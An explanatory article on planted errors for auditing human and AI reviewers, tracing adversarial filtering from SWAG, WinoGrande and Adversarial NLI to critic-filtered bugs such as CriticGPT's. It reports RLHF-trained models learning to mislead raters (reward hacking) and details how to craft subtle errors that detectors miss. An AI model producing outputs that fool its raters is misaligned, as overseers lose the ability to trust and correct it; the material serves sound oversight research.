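# Errors written by language models and filtered against a reference detector

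## Planted errors and the practice of filtering out easy items

A planted error is a flaw that an experimenter deliberately puts into a piece of work, recording where it is and what is wrong. Human or machine reviewers then examine the work, and the experimenter counts how many of the flaws they catch. Researchers use this method to audit the people and programs that check what AI systems produce. A language model can write such errors in bulk by rewriting correct outputs to try to make them subtly wrong. Many of these rewrites are too obviously wrong to be of much use, so some researchers show them to a reference detector, which may be a second model acting as critic or a panel of raters, and keep only the ones it misses. Builders of language benchmarks developed this kind of selection, called adversarial filtering, between 2018 and 2020 for a different purpose.

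### Why raters need auditing

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters routinely overlook an error, such as wrong units in a calculation, training does not discourage it. If the answers containing that error also happen to read more smoothly, training will make it more common. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still lists this kind of reward hacking, in which scores are high but answers are no better, as a significant open problem.

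In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects human raters' judgments. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, then gave people three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to judge correctness. After RLHF, the raters' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering setups, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Wen and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, which corresponds to the miss rate in work on planted errors.

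They could compute it because both tasks came with an answer key. Several readers without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 unit tests each. Most of the work people give to language models has no answer key. A log of the flaws that raters reported is no substitute, because it omits the flaws they missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out that somebody had already caught each of the natural errors in their test set, the mistakes a model had made unprompted. Counting misses requires knowing the flaws beforehand, and the direct way to know them is to insert them deliberately.

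### Detection, misses and false alarms

Suppose a user asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides 30 km out at 15 km/h and the same 30 km back at 30 km/h. The ride out takes two hours and the ride back takes one, so the cyclist covers 60 km in three hours, an average of 20 km/h. A language model told to make this answer subtly wrong might keep the correct travel times but then average the two speeds to get 22.5 km/h, instead of dividing total distance by total time.

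A rater who approves the second answer has missed the planted error. The first answer also has a job in the test. Shown to other raters as it stands, it is an unmodified control item, and a rater who rejects it has raised a false alarm. That gives three rates:

- detection rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors shown
- miss rate = 1 − detection rate
- false alarm rate = control items flagged ÷ control items shown

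The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a rater who rejects everything catches every planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewing setups. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the errors and made 512 comments, while the tool Reviewer3 caught 30 and made 125 comments. Systems that caught more errors tended to comment more, and nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right, so part of the gap may come simply from making more comments.

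Control items would not have fully solved this, because published papers contain natural errors, so a flag on an unaltered paper may be correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) addresses this problem in evaluating an AI checker of research papers. It planted 90 mistakes across 15 papers to estimate how many real mistakes the checker finds. Separately, it checked by hand whether each issue the checker had raised in 60 published papers was real. Checking by hand takes a lot of expert time. Short answers with a known solution, like the cyclist's, take much less time to use as controls.

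A rater who rejects the 22.5 km/h answer because "the ride out should take three hours" has given the right verdict for a wrong reason. Since the experimenter knows where the flaw is, they can apply a stricter rule and count the error as caught only if the rater's comment matches it. Litvak used a language model to judge whether they matched, with spot checks by hand.

### The trouble with easy errors

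An error that every reviewer catches adds the same amount to every score. Suppose a test has 100 planted errors, 80 of them obvious. Two reviewers catch all 80, but the first catches 10 of the 20 hard errors and the second catches 15, so they score 90% and 95%. Both scores look good, even though the first reviewer missed half of the hard errors. Most of the reviewing time also went to errors that both were certain to catch.

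Litvak reports that the first version of the psychology test failed because the errors were so basic that the models found them immediately. It took several revisions, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes, to get a test that separated the systems. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varies difficulty deliberately by planting errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Averaged over error types, almost every system's detection rate was higher for blatant errors than for subtle ones. A single detection rate therefore depends heavily on which errors are in the test. Someone has to decide how hard those errors should be, and adversarial filtering leaves most of that decision to a model.

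### SWAG and its quick defeat

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering for multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each SWAG question gives the start of a scene from a video caption ("a woman takes a seat at the piano") and four possible continuations, one of which is the caption that came next. The filtering was meant to fix a problem with wrong endings written by people, which contain stylistic traces called annotation artifacts. A model can use these traces, such as length or word choice, to pick the right answer without understanding the scene.

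Their remedy was to generate far more wrong endings than they needed and let classifiers throw out the ones that gave themselves away. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each context, of which nine were in play at any time. Each round then went as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
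3. In the test part, find the "easy" endings, those that the classifier scores below the real one.
4. Swap two easy endings per question for unused candidates that the classifier scores higher.

Because the split changes every round, the whole set gradually becomes hard for a classifier of that type, whichever part it trains on. The filter combined four deliberately shallow models that used features such as sentence length, word frequencies and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then saw the real ending among five generated ones, ranked the best two and marked gibberish. The real ending made the top two 73.7% of the time; otherwise it did not enter the set as a correct answer. Five workers voting together scored 88% on the finished questions. The best model scored 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

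The SWAG paper appeared in August 2018. In October, *BERT* (2018) introduced a pretrained language model that scored 86.3% on SWAG, above the 85.0% scored by SWAG's expert annotator.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT had learned mostly style. Given only the four endings, without the context, BERT still picked the right one 74.8% of the time. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the 59.2% that the best model in the SWAG paper had scored on the intact questions. The shallow committee had removed only the traces that shallow models can detect.

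The obvious fix, using BERT itself as the filter, worked only with endings from a stronger text generator. On SWAG's original endings, BERT's accuracy settled at around 75% however long the swapping went on. A filter can only select from the endings it is given, and the model used in 2018 had written too few that were good enough to swap in. With endings from GPT, accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag combined the better generator with the better filter, and added how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions. Two-sentence WikiHow endings were long enough for people to notice nonsense but still hard for BERT to classify. Three-sentence endings were easier for BERT too. On the final set, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The human score is high partly because the researchers removed questions on which people did badly. During construction, workers rated the endings, and the researchers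 replaced any generated ending that seemed realistic. At the end, they kept the contexts on which workers agreed most. On the video captions, this raised human accuracy from 60% to 94%.

### AFLite: filtering a set that already exists

The SWAG procedure needs an endless supply of machine-written wrong answers and a freshly trained model in every round. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, replaced it with a lighter algorithm, AFLite, that writes nothing and only deletes. Their questions follow the Winograd schema, a puzzle about what a pronoun refers to. "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" points to the trophy; change "large" to "small" and it points to the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions in pairs, and three other workers checked each one, which left 53,000. The filtering came after that check:

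1. Fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions, then set those aside for good.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 questions, and let each predict the answers to the questions it did not train on.
4. Give every question a score, the share of those predictions that were correct.
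5. Delete up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, as long as their score is at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with what is left. Stop once a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The reasoning is that a question probably contains a giveaway if a linear classifier can repeatedly predict its answer from the embedding. Simple word counts hardly reveal some of these giveaways. For example, the right answer and the pronoun often both appeared near positive words, or both near negative ones. AFLite kept 12,282 questions, on which RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people 94.0%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5%, according to figures collected in *WinoWhat* (2025), so models took longer to do well on this set than on SWAG, but they eventually did.

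Winograd schemas work as pairs, and AFLite often deleted only one half. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of questions left without their partner at about a third. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts it at slightly more than half and reports that many of the surviving sentences do not meet the criteria for a Winograd schema. AFLite filters only on predictability, so it does nothing to preserve the other properties that make an item good.

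Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, supplied the theory. Take a set of items S and a family of simple classifiers. Train a classifier on a random part of S, test it on the rest, and average the accuracy over all ways of making the split. They call the result the representation bias of S, and the ideal filter would find the subset, of at least some minimum size, for which it is lowest. Nobody can compute that directly, because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially. But the bias breaks down into a sum over single items:

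R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ p(i)

where |S| is the number of items and p(i) is the probability that a classifier trained without item i predicts its label correctly. Deleting the items with the highest p(i), then re-estimating, is a greedy approximation to the ideal. The repetition matters. When they filtered in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on the result, against 62.6% for the full procedure on a set of the same size.

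Those figures come from SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa had scored 92.6% on the unfiltered data. Much of what the filter removed was clearly artifact, because a version of the model that saw only the second sentence, and so could not do the task as intended, fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may be removing questions that were simply easy. The algorithm cannot distinguish these from questions that contain a giveaway.

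### Writing until the model fails

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people instead of SWAG's text generator to write the examples. A crowdworker received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence with that relation to the passage. A model immediately predicted the label, and the worker could see its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later ones. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and used it in the next round.

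A sentence that fools the model may do so because the worker got the label wrong. So two other people checked every item that fooled it, with a third to break ties, and only confirmed items went into the test sets. The paper gives the share of all written items that the model got wrong, before and after this check:

| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Of these, confirmed by other people |
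|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% of items | 18.33% of items |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% |

About six in ten apparent successes held up when checked in the first round, but only about half did in the later rounds, against stronger models. The share would fall this way if workers kept making mistakes at a similar rate while valid ways to fool the model became rarer. The checking seems to have worked, since a linguist who reviewed 500 items per round flagged only 3 to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

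### From benchmarks to planted errors

The basic loop of adversarial filtering carries over directly to planted errors. A model produces more rewrites than the test needs, a reference detector is run over them, and the ones it misses are kept. A weak writer limits what any filter can achieve. The surviving rewrites are hard for the detector that selected them, but a newer model may handle them easily within months, as BERT did with SWAG. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also found that the choice of filtering model can change the ranking of the models under test. The endings-only experiment on SWAG has a close counterpart, in which a critic tries to pick out the rewrites without seeing the question they answer. If it succeeds, it may be detecting a way of writing, and its detection rate would then be weak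 evidence of its ability to find mistakes.

Labels in a planted-error set have less support than those in SWAG or WinoGrande. In SWAG, the correct ending is what happened next in the video, and a generated ending only has to be a worse choice. In WinoGrande, three people had confirmed the answers before AFLite deleted anything. In a planted-error set, the label "wrong" is correct only if the model's rewrite is actually wrong. Suppose the model had changed "three hours" in the cyclist's answer to "180 minutes" and left the 20 km/h alone. The item would be labelled as containing an error, a good critic would find none, and the filter would count this as a miss and keep the item. With a better detector, such invalid rewrites make up a larger share of the surviving items, because the detector catches more of the real errors but never these. A similar problem appeared in HellaSwag, where BERT's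 accuracy rose when workers removed the endings that sounded realistic, so some of the difficulty the filter had produced came from "wrong" answers that were reasonable.

The reviewer's task also differs. People answering a SWAG question know that exactly one of the four endings is right, so they can compare them. A rater of model outputs usually sees a single answer and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. Rating therefore requires control items, which the multiple-choice benchmarks never needed.

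SWAG, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI all use crowdworkers to confirm that each item is sound, and discard items where the workers disagree with the label. This suits a benchmark for models, which is meant to collect questions that people can answer and models cannot. An audit of human raters, however, needs flaws that people overlook. A validity check that dropped every rewrite in which ordinary raters see no error would remove successful planted errors along with invalid rewrites, and raters would look excellent on the remaining items. Confirmation has to come instead from experts with more time than the raters get, from running the code, or from comparing the rewrite with the original answer, which the raters never see.

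## Prompting a model to turn a correct output into a subtly wrong one

The experimenter gives a language model a correct output and asks for the same text with one error. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models repair faulty programs, includes the full prompt used for this step. The model receives a programming task, a correct solution, one of five broad types of bug, and a single permitted action, such as changing one line from a given selection. The bug must be "HARD", not an easy one such as a typo or an undeclared variable. Every other line must stay exactly as it was, and the changed line may not carry a new comment. The model returns the altered program and names the subtype of bug it chose, such as an off-by-one error.

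Several of these restrictions keep the measurement valid. If the model also tidied up the surrounding code, the two versions would differ in many places and the experimenter would not have a single known flaw. A comment beside the bug could lead the reviewer straight to it.

Edits to prose need similar rules. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the writer received a paper's full source text and a description of the error wanted, and returned one edit. A program accepted the edit only if the passage it replaced occurred exactly once, the new wording differed from the old, the citations still pointed to the same works and the paper still compiled. Otherwise the writer tried again. Each published example includes the original wording, the altered wording and an explanation of the error. The labels also need checking, because one edit in the category for dropping a factor from an equation actually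 adds a factor of one half.

None of those automatic checks concerns how noticeable the error is. That depends on the writer and on how the experimenter steers it.

### Leaving the choice to the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model for an error without specifying what kind. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) began roughly this way in *Beyond Imitation* when they built a test for AI reviewers of machine-learning papers. They picked sentences at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the paragraph around each one to create a contradiction. Some of the errors overturned a claim in the abstract, while others changed a minor implementation detail, so a detection rate that counts them equally is hard to interpret.

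In code, letting a model choose which error to insert can also make the errors too similar. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives the models that write its bugs a list of bug types, partly because they otherwise tend to write one kind, usually faulty conditions such as a comparison with the wrong boundary. A reviewer who got used to that kind would score higher on such a set than on a varied one.

Teo and colleagues responded by selecting where each error would go, rather than leaving the choice to the model writing it. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each paper into a graph whose nodes are claims, pieces of evidence, methods, implementation details and theorems, each with an exact quotation. They measured a node's distance as the number of links between it and the nearest main claim. They then picked one node at random for each distance and gave GPT-4.1 the relevant paragraph with a description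 of the point to contradict. This produced 1,164 errors from 257 papers. One error removed a learned scaling factor from an equation in a paper whose model relied on that scaling.

All the reviewing systems they tested caught fewer errors as the distance grew, apart from an irregularity at distance 6, where only 18 papers remained. Their own system, which wrote four reviews per paper and got credit if any identified the error, caught more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims. So where an error is placed affects how hard it is to catch, even when the same model writes it from the same instructions. The reason is less clear. A review has limited room, so a system may notice a slip in a training detail but leave it out, which would count as a miss.

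### Asking for a type of error

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, steered the writer with a fixed list of three types. They wanted bad answers for preference training, in which a model learns to favour good answers over bad ones. The model in training wrote its own bad answers. It received a question, the correct answer and one of these types:

- correctness: a wrong fact or a wrong calculation
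- logic: a contradiction, an unsupported conclusion or some other flaw in the reasoning
- hallucination: information with no basis in reality

Suppose a user asks about a $200 coat with 25% off in a sale, plus a coupon for a further 10% off the sale price. The correct answer is that the sale brings the price down to $150 and the coupon takes off another $15, so the user pays $135 and saves $65, or 32.5%. Given this answer and the list, a model might produce the following:

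- correctness: the coupon takes off $12.50, so the user pays $137.50 and saves $62.50, or 31.25%
- logic: the two discounts add up to 35%, so the user pays $130 and saves $70
- hallucination: the sums stay right, but the answer adds that federal law requires shops to apply coupons last

The list produces varied errors and lets the experimenter report a detection rate for each type, but it does little to control how noticeable the errors are. A model could meet the "correctness" request with an obvious error, such as claiming that the coat now costs $900.

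Rao and colleagues wanted answers that were only moderately wrong, and training on them had clear effects. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 42.4% to 60.2% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness and from 47.2% to 56.5% on competition mathematics. Llama3-8B also became more truthful but fell from 68.5% to 62.9% on a reasoning test. The researchers suggest that poorly made errors may explain some of the declines. The results are weak evidence about whether the errors were subtle, because a rewritten answer can be useful for training as long as it is worse than the original, even if every reader would spot the mistake.

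### Asking for a level of subtlety

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* produced graded errors by giving the writer model a second instruction, the severity level. It defined subtle, clear and blatant versions of four types of error, and split these twelve combinations into 33 narrower recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the errors for the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those for the machine-learning papers. Each paper received one error from every combination, spread over three copies with no more than four errors in each.

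For numerical errors, "subtle" means a small mismatch between two numbers that should agree, "clear" includes swapped digits, and "blatant" includes a number that is wrong by a factor of ten. Applied to the coat, the three levels might give:

- subtle: the user saves $65, or 32.8%
- clear: the user pays $153 and saves $65
- blatant: the user saves $650

The levels control how far the number is from the truth, not how easily a rater will overlook the error. All three versions contradict other numbers in the same answer, so anyone who redoes the arithmetic will find the mistake. The 35% answer from the previous list is a more serious error than 32.8%, but it contains no such contradiction, and a hurried rater could also make the mistake of adding percentages.

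The audit found a similar mismatch between an error's label and how hard it was to catch. The table gives the average share of errors that the AI reviewers caught, excluding two reviewers that caught almost none.

| Papers | Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Astrophysics | Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Astrophysics | Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
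| Astrophysics | General issues | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine learning | Citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Machine learning | Numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Machine learning | Mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| Machine learning | General issues | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

The gap between subtle and blatant errors appears in every row, so the instruction has some effect. With only 15 papers per field, though, the upward trend in astrophysics was statistically significant only for citations. In machine learning, it was significant for everything except general issues.

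The type of error often mattered more than its subtlety level. In both fields, reviewers caught blatant citation errors less often than subtle errors of any other type. The researchers warn that the levels are comparable only within a type, and citations show why. One subtle edit changed a figure quoted from another paper from 14.3% to 16.5%. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so however well or badly the model wrote the error, a reviewer has to know or look up the cited paper to notice it.

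For general issues, however, reviewers caught more "subtle" errors than "clear" ones in both fields. The subtle recipes included typos, such as "affect" for "effect", which are easy to see. The clear ones included phantom evidence, such as a passing reference to preliminary checks that the paper never reports. A reviewer has to search the whole paper to notice that the checks are missing.

Individual edits also don't always fit their labels well. One mathematical edit labeled subtle starts a sum at n = 0 instead of n = 1, which causes a division by zero in the first term. Another, labeled blatant, replaces 1/(1 − v²) with 1/√(1 − v²) in a formula from relativity. Many readers would probably find the first error more obvious.

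### Choosing the place from a model's attention

An older method aimed its errors at the weak spots of a particular detector. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, built a tool called BugFarm that reads a model's attention weights. These are numbers inside a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that govern how much each token (a word or symbol) contributes to the model's representation of the others. The researchers reasoned that a change to a statement with little attention would barely alter the representation of the whole program, so a detector built on that model would struggle to tell the faulty version from the correct one. For each block of Java code, BugFarm works as follows:

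1. Run the code through the model and average the attention weights over all its layers.
2. For each token, average the attention it receives from the other tokens.
3. Mark the 10% of tokens with the lowest averages.
4. Select the 10% of statements in which marked tokens make up the largest share.
5. Ask GPT-3.5 for up to three faulty versions that change only those statements.
6. Discard any version that does not parse, or whose changed statements no longer rank among the least attended.

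Ibrahimzada and colleagues then ran the projects' existing tests to confirm which versions were faulty. They compared the confirmed bugs with those of two earlier generators, µBERT and LEAM, using small language models fine-tuned to label code as buggy or correct. In the comparison most favourable to BugFarm, a detector trained on LEAM's bugs missed 58.5% of BugFarm's and 41.7% of µBERT's. BugFarm's edits were also larger, changing 3.2 statements on average against 2.0 for µBERT and 2.7 for LEAM, so an error did not have to be small to escape these detectors.

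It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the attention weights, because BugFarm also used a more capable model to write its bugs than its rivals did. µBERT fills in masked tokens with a small code model, and LEAM applies learned grammar rules. When the researchers trained the detectors on real bugs instead, the gaps narrowed, and one detector missed 38.9% of BugFarm's bugs and 38.7% of µBERT's. But those detectors labelled only 49% to 58% of programs correctly on evenly split test sets, which is close to guessing, so their miss rates are weak evidence about any of the three tools.

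The method also needs access to the detector's internal weights, which the companies behind the strongest current models do not release. It cannot be used with human raters, who have no attention weights. Filtering also targets a particular detector but needs only its verdicts.

### How rewrites go wrong

A model asked for an error can satisfy the request with a misspelling. A typo is a real flaw, but a rater who doesn't mention it may have thought it unimportant. The prompt should therefore ban trivial errors, though the ban will cover only the kinds the experimenter thought of in advance.

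The request can also be a problem, because deliberately spoiling a correct answer looks like sabotage. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* lists mass-producing plausible faulty code among the possible misuses of its method. A model trained to avoid such uses may refuse, or it may comply and add a note saying what it changed. The experimenter can detect a refusal and ask again. But if the model refuses mostly on sensitive subjects, such as drug doses or security code, the finished set will contain too few errors in areas where missed errors do the most harm.

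The rule that everything else must stay the same causes a harder problem. It means the experimenter knows where the error is, but it also stops the writer from carrying the error through. In the coat example, someone who adds the percentages also gets the price and the saving wrong. A model that may change only one number leaves the rest of the correct calculation in place, where it contradicts the new number. Some of the audit's recipes rely on such contradictions. In one, the writer changed a running time from 4 minutes to 6 but left the sentence's claim of a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours, which works out at 3.9 minutes. The contradiction makes the error easy to verify, but it also lets the reviewer find it without understanding the subject.

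*Precise Debugging Benchmark* comes closer to larger, coherent errors in a second test set, where the writer may change a block of several neighbouring lines. For blocks of up to four lines, the researchers kept a bug only if the program still failed its tests after every possible partial repair, which ensures that the lines form one fault. A computer can check this by running each version, but there is no equally easy check for an argument in prose.

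The wording of an edit can also reveal it. In several of the audit's published examples, the writer added material to the original. One edit added shares of 40% and 75% to a sentence that had contained no percentages, and another extended an eight-word sentence with a long statement about combining all the data. If a set contained many such edits, a reviewer could score well by distrusting any sentence with more detail than it needs. Unaltered control items would not expose this habit, because they lack the additions. One remedy is to have the same model lengthen or rephrase some of the controls while keeping them correct.

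### Do the errors look natural?

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* has the most direct test of whether inserted bugs look natural. It mixed 100 of its faulty programs with 100 from an older collection, DebugBench, matched for subject and number of bugs. Judges with more than five years of Python experience saw each task and program and decided whether the bug had occurred naturally or a language model had inserted it. They were right 55.0% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, though the 95% confidence interval (48.1% to 61.7%) means they may have a modest ability to tell the two apart.

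The comparison set, DebugBench, is the weak point. The researchers conclude that experts could not reliably distinguish the generated bugs from natural ones, yet in the same appendix they describe DebugBench as a "human-validated synthetic debugging benchmark". If its bugs are also synthetic, the judges were comparing two sets of artificial bugs, and one would expect a result near 50% even if both sets looked quite unlike the mistakes programmers make.

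Another experiment in the same work bears on style, although the researchers ran it to study whether models had memorised the solutions. On a sample of 500 programs, they had a language model rewrite the correct solution before a model inserted the bug. In one condition the same model did both, and in the other a different model inserted the bug. If a clash of styles helped to reveal the bug, the second condition should have been easier. The models under test fixed 86.6% of the bugs in the first condition and 86.8% in the second, so there is no sign of such an effect. However, a single line of code leaves much less room for style than a rewritten paragraph does.

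For prose, Teo and colleagues asked human raters to judge 50 of their contradictions. The raters said 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, while only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. This suggests that fitting a contradiction into the surrounding text is a bigger problem than phrasing it. Teo and colleagues point out that inserting a contradiction may disrupt a passage whoever writes it. Readers may also find some unedited paragraphs of machine-learning papers incoherent, so the edits may not account for all of the 34%.

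They argue that any unnaturalness in the errors should make their test easier, and that the systems did worse on real mistakes. On a set of withdrawn papers, their own system identified the stated reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases, or 26% under a looser standard. But the withdrawn papers came largely from theoretical mathematics and physics, and some authors gave only a vague reason for withdrawing. The gap between the two tests therefore reflects the difficulty of the subject and the scoring as well as the naturalness of the errors.

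Ibrahimzada and colleagues had 97 people judge 300 altered programs that had passed all the existing tests. The participants found BugFarm's changes harder to judge than those of the other two tools. But they saw the original code beside the altered version, so they already knew what had changed and only had to decide whether it mattered. A rater in an audit has to find the change first.

### Whether asking for subtlety is enough

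Prompted models seem to write harder errors than mechanical rules do. In an early pilot, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* made bugs with simple substitutions that software testers use, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Leading models repaired at least 90% of those programs. When language models wrote the bugs, the nine models tested repaired between 67% and 85% of the full pool, even though they had been told that every program was faulty.

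Asking for a hard bug still did not reliably produce one. The researchers removed 1,838 of the 7,589 programs, about a quarter, as too easy because at least seven of the nine models had repaired each one perfectly. In the remaining set, difficulty also varied by writer. Models fixed 83.1% of the bugs written by GPT-5.1-Codex and 67.6% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both writers had received the same prompt.

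In the reviewer audit, the three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the errors written to the subtle recipes. With one of these systems as the reference detector, an experimenter would keep roughly 27% to 43% of the errors, and so would need about 2.3 to 3.7 rewrites for each one kept. Asking for subtlety therefore reduces the number of rewrites needed but doesn't replace filtering. These figures come entirely from AI reviewers. None of these studies measured how often people overlook the errors when nobody has told them where to look.

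## Keeping only the errors a critic model misses

To filter out the errors that are too easy to spot, the experimenter takes these steps for every correct output:

1. Ask a language model for a rewrite with one error in it, plus a note of what it changed and why the result is wrong.
2. Run a validity check, and drop the rewrite if the supposed error is correct or harmless.
3. Give the rewrite to the reference detector, without the original or the note, and collect its complaints.
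4. Compare the complaints with the note.
5. Discard the rewrite if any complaint matches the planted error. Otherwise keep it.

In the cyclist example, the experimenter would discard the 22.5 km/h answer if the detector flagged the averaging of the two speeds as an error. The experimenter would keep the answer if the detector marked it correct or flagged only something else, such as the travel times.

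Whether a detector misses an error also depends on how the experimenter runs it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of experiment proposals, one from a published machine-learning paper and the other a copy with a flaw planted in its method, and asked them to pick the sounder one. When the models scored each proposal alone, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points. On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one proposal contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. More reasoning effort also helped.

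The detector should work under the same conditions as the raters, with one answer at a time and no warning. If it could compare each answer with the original, it would catch errors that the raters are unlikely to notice, and the filter would discard them.

### Matching a complaint to the planted error

Step 4 can go wrong in two ways. If the experimenter sees a match where there is none, the filter discards an error that the detector missed. If the experimenter overlooks a real match, the filter keeps an error that the detector caught, and the surviving set is easier than it seems.

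The crudest rule is based only on the model's verdict, not its complaint. In *Tampered ML*, a model that picks at random between the two proposals in a pair is right half the time. Ebadian and colleagues therefore counted a pair as solved only if the model chose the original in both orders of presentation, which happens a quarter of the time with random guessing. They used this rule to remove the pairs that a group of models had solved, which left 1,858 pairs.

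They also checked whether the models had made correct choices for the right reasons. For pairs that a model had got right in only one order, where luck should be most common, a second model compared the first model's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. The more capable models had identified the flaw in more than 86% of these cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 75.7%. The models therefore usually had the right reason for a correct choice, but in about a quarter of cases Claude Haiku 4.5 had given only part of it or none.

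People can check whether a critique's reasons match the planted bug. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors a description of the bug and asked them to rate whether a critique had pointed it out, from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). The contractors agreed with each other more on this question than on vaguer ones, such as whether a critique contained nitpicks.

Language models are cheaper judges than people when there are thousands of comparisons to make. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and took the majority verdict. When the judges split or were unsure, one of them judged the comparison again with access to the whole paper. The three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 comparisons, and the second judgment reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. Judges can still agree on a wrong verdict, and the results were compared with a human annotator's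 on only one paper.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, a test set of errors planted in machine-learning papers, used no judge at all in the filtering step. Their detector had to quote the passages it considered wrong, and a program compared each quotation with the passages known to contain the error:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one passage into the other) ÷ (words in the longer passage)

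An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. If a passage has several sentences, the program also scores every run of consecutive sentences and keeps the highest score. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

Suppose the cyclist's altered answer includes the 11-word sentence "So the average speed for the whole ride is 22.5 km/h". A detector that quotes all of it except "So" is one edit away and scores 0.91, while one that quotes only "whole ride is 22.5 km/h" is six edits away and scores 0.45. The filter would count the shorter quotation as a miss and keep the item, even though the detector had found the mistake. The rule also ignores the detector's explanation, so quoting the right sentence for the wrong reason counts as a catch.

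In a pilot on 20 papers, Xi and colleagues checked the word-comparison rule against their own reading of the detectors' output. The rule recognised 79% of the 42 detections they had confirmed by hand and wrongly reported a detection in about 10% of the 148 cases without one. When they added a language model as judge and accepted a match from either method, the share of detections recognised rose to 90%. In a later check of 253 cases, this combined rule agreed with human annotators 246 times. They used the combined rule to score models on the finished test, but used only the word comparison for the filter.

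### CriticGPT: people write the errors

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used a loose version of the filter to build training data for CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Contractors, rather than language models, wrote the errors. They edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming requests and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.

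The contractors then had to confirm that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three samples, so a bug that it caught twice could stay. The team did not strictly enforce this rule. They report that the check still made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the researchers themselves, but they give no figures.

McAleese and colleagues also replaced the critic twice during the project. Much of the data had to contain bugs that ChatGPT missed, and much of it bugs that an early CriticGPT missed. Adversarial NLI also upgraded its model between rounds, but it reported each round separately. McAleese and colleagues merged everything into one training set, so "hard for the critic" means different things for different bugs.

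After planting a bug, the contractor rated three model-written critiques of the altered code and a fourth based on the contractor's own description of the bug. A known bug gave raters something definite to look for, and they agreed more often about which critique was better. In automated tests judged by GPT-4, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

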